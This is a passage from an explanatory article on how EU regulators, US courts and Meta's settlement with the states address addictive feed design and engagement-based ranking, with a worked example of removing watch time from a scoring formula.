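Article 38 requires these large services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict, for example, a person's interests. A list of what is popular in the user's country would usually qualify. The company does not have to make this version the default. Since most people keep the default, a company can comply while nearly all of its users stay on the personalised feed.

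### The findings on addictive design

The European Commission began investigating TikTok in February 2024 and issued preliminary findings on its design on 6 February 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system as addictive features. In the Commission's view, a constant supply of new videos puts users on "autopilot", a state that resembles the impulsive self in the chips model.

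Nairametrics' *EU rules TikTok’s addictive design breaches law, risks 6% global turnover fine* (2026) explains why the Commission thought TikTok's existing safeguards were too weak. The app applies a one-hour daily limit to users aged 13 to 17, but they can easily dismiss the warning. Parents can set controls through the Family Pairing feature, but this takes time and technical skill. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and argued that no single approach to screen time suits everyone.

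The Commission suggested that TikTok gradually disable infinite scroll, add screen-time breaks, including at night, and adjust its recommender system (Help Net Security, *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm*, 2026). TikTok can respond in writing before any final decision. That decision may be some way off, since appeals over earlier findings have taken a year or more, according to a researcher quoted in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

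On 10 July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission again objected to infinite scroll and autoplay and found that Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health.

### The "For You" findings and watch time

In its February findings, the Commission asked TikTok to adjust its recommender system without specifying how. On 6 November 2026, it issued preliminary findings about the "For You" feed itself, specifically the signals its algorithm uses.

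Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* describes the Commission's reasoning. If someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, the system takes this as a sign of interest and recommends more, which could worsen an existing eating disorder. TikTok tries to vary its recommendations, but the Commission thinks this does too little to reduce repetition. It also found that tapping "not interested" may not change the feed, because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit choices.

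The Commission therefore wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, make the controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. According to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*, the Commission also wants TikTok to "disable viewing time as an indicator to recommend content". TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that its users have direct control over what they see.

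An invented scoring formula shows what the two main changes would do:

score = minutes watched + 5 × chance of a like − 5 × chance of "not interested"

| | Predicted minutes watched | Chance of a like | Chance of "not interested" | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dieting video | 0.8 | 4% | 6% | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Cooking video | 0.4 | 5% | 1% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The dieting video ranks first because this user lingers on such videos, even though she is six times as likely to reject it. Removing viewing time puts the cooking video first. Keeping viewing time but raising the weight on "not interested" above 7 has the same effect and would be a smaller change to the system.

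Deleting one term from the formula may not be enough to disable viewing time. The model that predicts likes probably also learns from how long people watched earlier videos, so a user who lingered on dieting videos could still get a high predicted chance of liking the next one. The Commission's wording seems to cover this use too. If so, TikTok would have to retrain its models without viewing time.

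A system that relies more on explicit preferences would have little information about people who rarely like anything or tap a button. The company would need to collect more of these preferences, for example with short surveys.

An independent audit supports the Commission's doubts about the "not interested" button. Origo's *A TikTok egyik legfontosabb gombja nem is működik mindig?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes how researchers at Northeastern University had automated accounts watch more than 200 videos to signal an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Some accounts then tapped the button on these videos, while others scrolled past. Tapping usually worked better than scrolling at first, but the unwanted videos soon returned once the accounts stopped tapping. Cooking videos came back especially fast. The audit used automated accounts and covered only three topics, but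 a designer could easily repeat it on any feed. A simple remedy would be to keep a rejection in force until the user withdraws it.

### The American verdicts

In the United States, a law called Section 230 largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, which gives plaintiffs a reason to challenge features such as autoplay instead of particular videos. Massachusetts's highest court ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 does not block the state's design claims against Meta, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

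In March 2026, in the first of thousands of lawsuits to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge let the verdict stand in June. The verdict does not bind other juries, but lawyers on both sides use test cases like this one to estimate what similar claims are worth.

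In New Mexico, a jury found in the same month that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law 75,000 times, and imposed $375 million in penalties. In August the court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. (A $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed in October concerned statements about privacy and hate speech, not the design of the feed.)

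A second Los Angeles trial, over claims against Snapchat's owner, Snap, ended without a verdict. The plaintiffs, aged 16 and 18, said that features such as autoplay and infinite scroll had led them to use social media compulsively. TikTok, YouTube and Meta settled first. CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* reports that Snap settled on 2 November, after jury selection had begun. The companies deny designing their services to addict young people, and a Meta spokesperson quoted in The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* said "we stand by our record".

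### Meta's settlement with the states

The states accused Meta of designing Instagram to be addictive, knowingly exposing young users to harm and misleading the public about it. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and eight days later the judge approved a settlement in which Meta admitted no liability.

Reports of the agreement's size differ. *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General, 2026) gives a range of $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion, depending on whether TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms. Meta (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion. PPC Land added up the payments listed in the agreement and got $12.19 billion to $17.21 billion. The states count 51 participants: 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta counts 52 because it includes Texas, which the agreement lists only as eligible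 to join.

The main terms apply to users aged 13 to 17:

| Term | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, and no access from midnight to 6am | When and how long teenagers can use the feed | How the feed ranks posts |
| A notice after 15 minutes of continuous use, and pauses at 60 and 90 minutes a day | Teenagers get more chances to stop | What they see if they continue |
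| No push notifications from 10pm to 7am or during school hours, with some exceptions | Fewer prompts to open the app | Notifications at other times |
| Hidden like counts | Teenagers can't see how popular a post is | The ranking can still use likes |
| An optional chronological feed of accounts they follow | Those who choose it get no personalised ranking | The personalised feed for everyone else |

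A parent can relax the time limits. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes the rule on like counts as a ban, but PPC Land's account of the agreement shows that a parent can also restore the counts. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour per app and the night block will run from 10pm to 7am. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the chronological feed, and until late February 2027 to make most other changes.

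Whether a feature is a default or an option will probably matter a great deal, as it did when Meta first tried hiding like counts. Under the settlement, Meta must hide like counts by default, but teenagers have to choose the chronological feed themselves. Meta must offer them that feed every 90 days unless they turn off the reminders, and it may not preselect either answer. This should lead more teenagers to switch, but most will probably keep the ranked feed.

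Hiding like counts could also make likes a slightly better measure. If teenagers can't see how many likes a post has, their own likes may depend more on the post itself and less on its popularity, which swayed people's choices in the MusicLab experiment.

### Is a ranking protected speech?

In November 2025, Meta challenged SB 976, a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. It argued that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The complaint (Meta, 2025) describes Meta's services as places where billions of people share ideas and discuss politics and public health. On this view, limiting the feed restricts what people can read as well as how a company presents it.

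Whether a company can defend its ranking as protected speech may depend on what the algorithm optimises. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to remove or demote under its own standards as protected expression, but said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave. A company that ranks posts only by predicted engagement may therefore have a weaker claim than one that also scores them for quality. The company could reply that giving a comment 15 times the weight of a like is an editorial choice.

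In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech. The dispute continues, and in November Google, Meta and TikTok sued California over a law that bars under-16s from "addictive features". Meta agreed to the terms of the settlement with the states, so the settlement does not resolve whether these feeds are protected speech.

### Does the evidence justify the rules?

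Experiments have not established that ranking harms teenagers' health, because the studies of beliefs and well-being mostly involved adults. A social media researcher told Stokel-Walker that courts and policymakers are still testing whether "addictive" is the correct term.

How much this objection matters depends on the legal question. The DSA concerns risks, so the Commission has to show that a company failed to assess or reduce them adequately, not that the feed harmed a particular person. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether two companies had harmed one young woman, and its verdict is poor evidence about harm to the average teenager.

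The settlement could produce better evidence. Researchers could compare teenagers in Georgia, which joined, with those in Florida, which did not, before and after the limits take effect. They would need to measure sleep and total screen time as well as time on Instagram, because Meta says teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. An independent auditor will assess how well the new features work. Meta also says it will share data with a new research foundation, but PPC Land found no mention of one in the agreement.

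### Do rules on features leave the real problem alone?

A feed that ranks angry posts first will still do so when a teenager's use is limited to two hours. EPIC, an American privacy group, makes a related criticism in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), arguing that more is needed to address the "abusive underlying data practices" behind the harm.

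But some rules on features can weaken the incentive to hold people's attention. In the chips model, raising moreishness p from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the average number of unwanted items per session from 4 to 9. Suppose that a pause always appears five items after the user would rather stop, and that the user then leaves. The average number of unwanted items becomes

p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵

which is 2.7 when p is 0.8 and 3.7 when p is 0.9. Making the feed more moreish now gains the company one extra item per session instead of five. Most of this effect would disappear if users dismissed the pause as easily as the Commission says they dismiss TikTok's warnings.

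Rules on features also create new targets. Videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards Meta's daily limit, which PPC Land describes as an incentive to move teenagers to longer videos. The agreement guards against some gaming because its exemption does not cover compilations or videos padded to reach 22 minutes. However, it does not stop Meta from recommending more genuine 25-minute videos before a teenager reaches the limit.

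One term of the settlement does affect recommendations directly. Meta must keep interrupting repeated exposure to posts that are acceptable individually but may be harmful in large numbers, such as posts about weight or muscular bodies. A formula that scores each post separately can't do this, because the tenth such post may score as highly as the first. Meta could instead limit these posts to two in every ten, whatever their scores.
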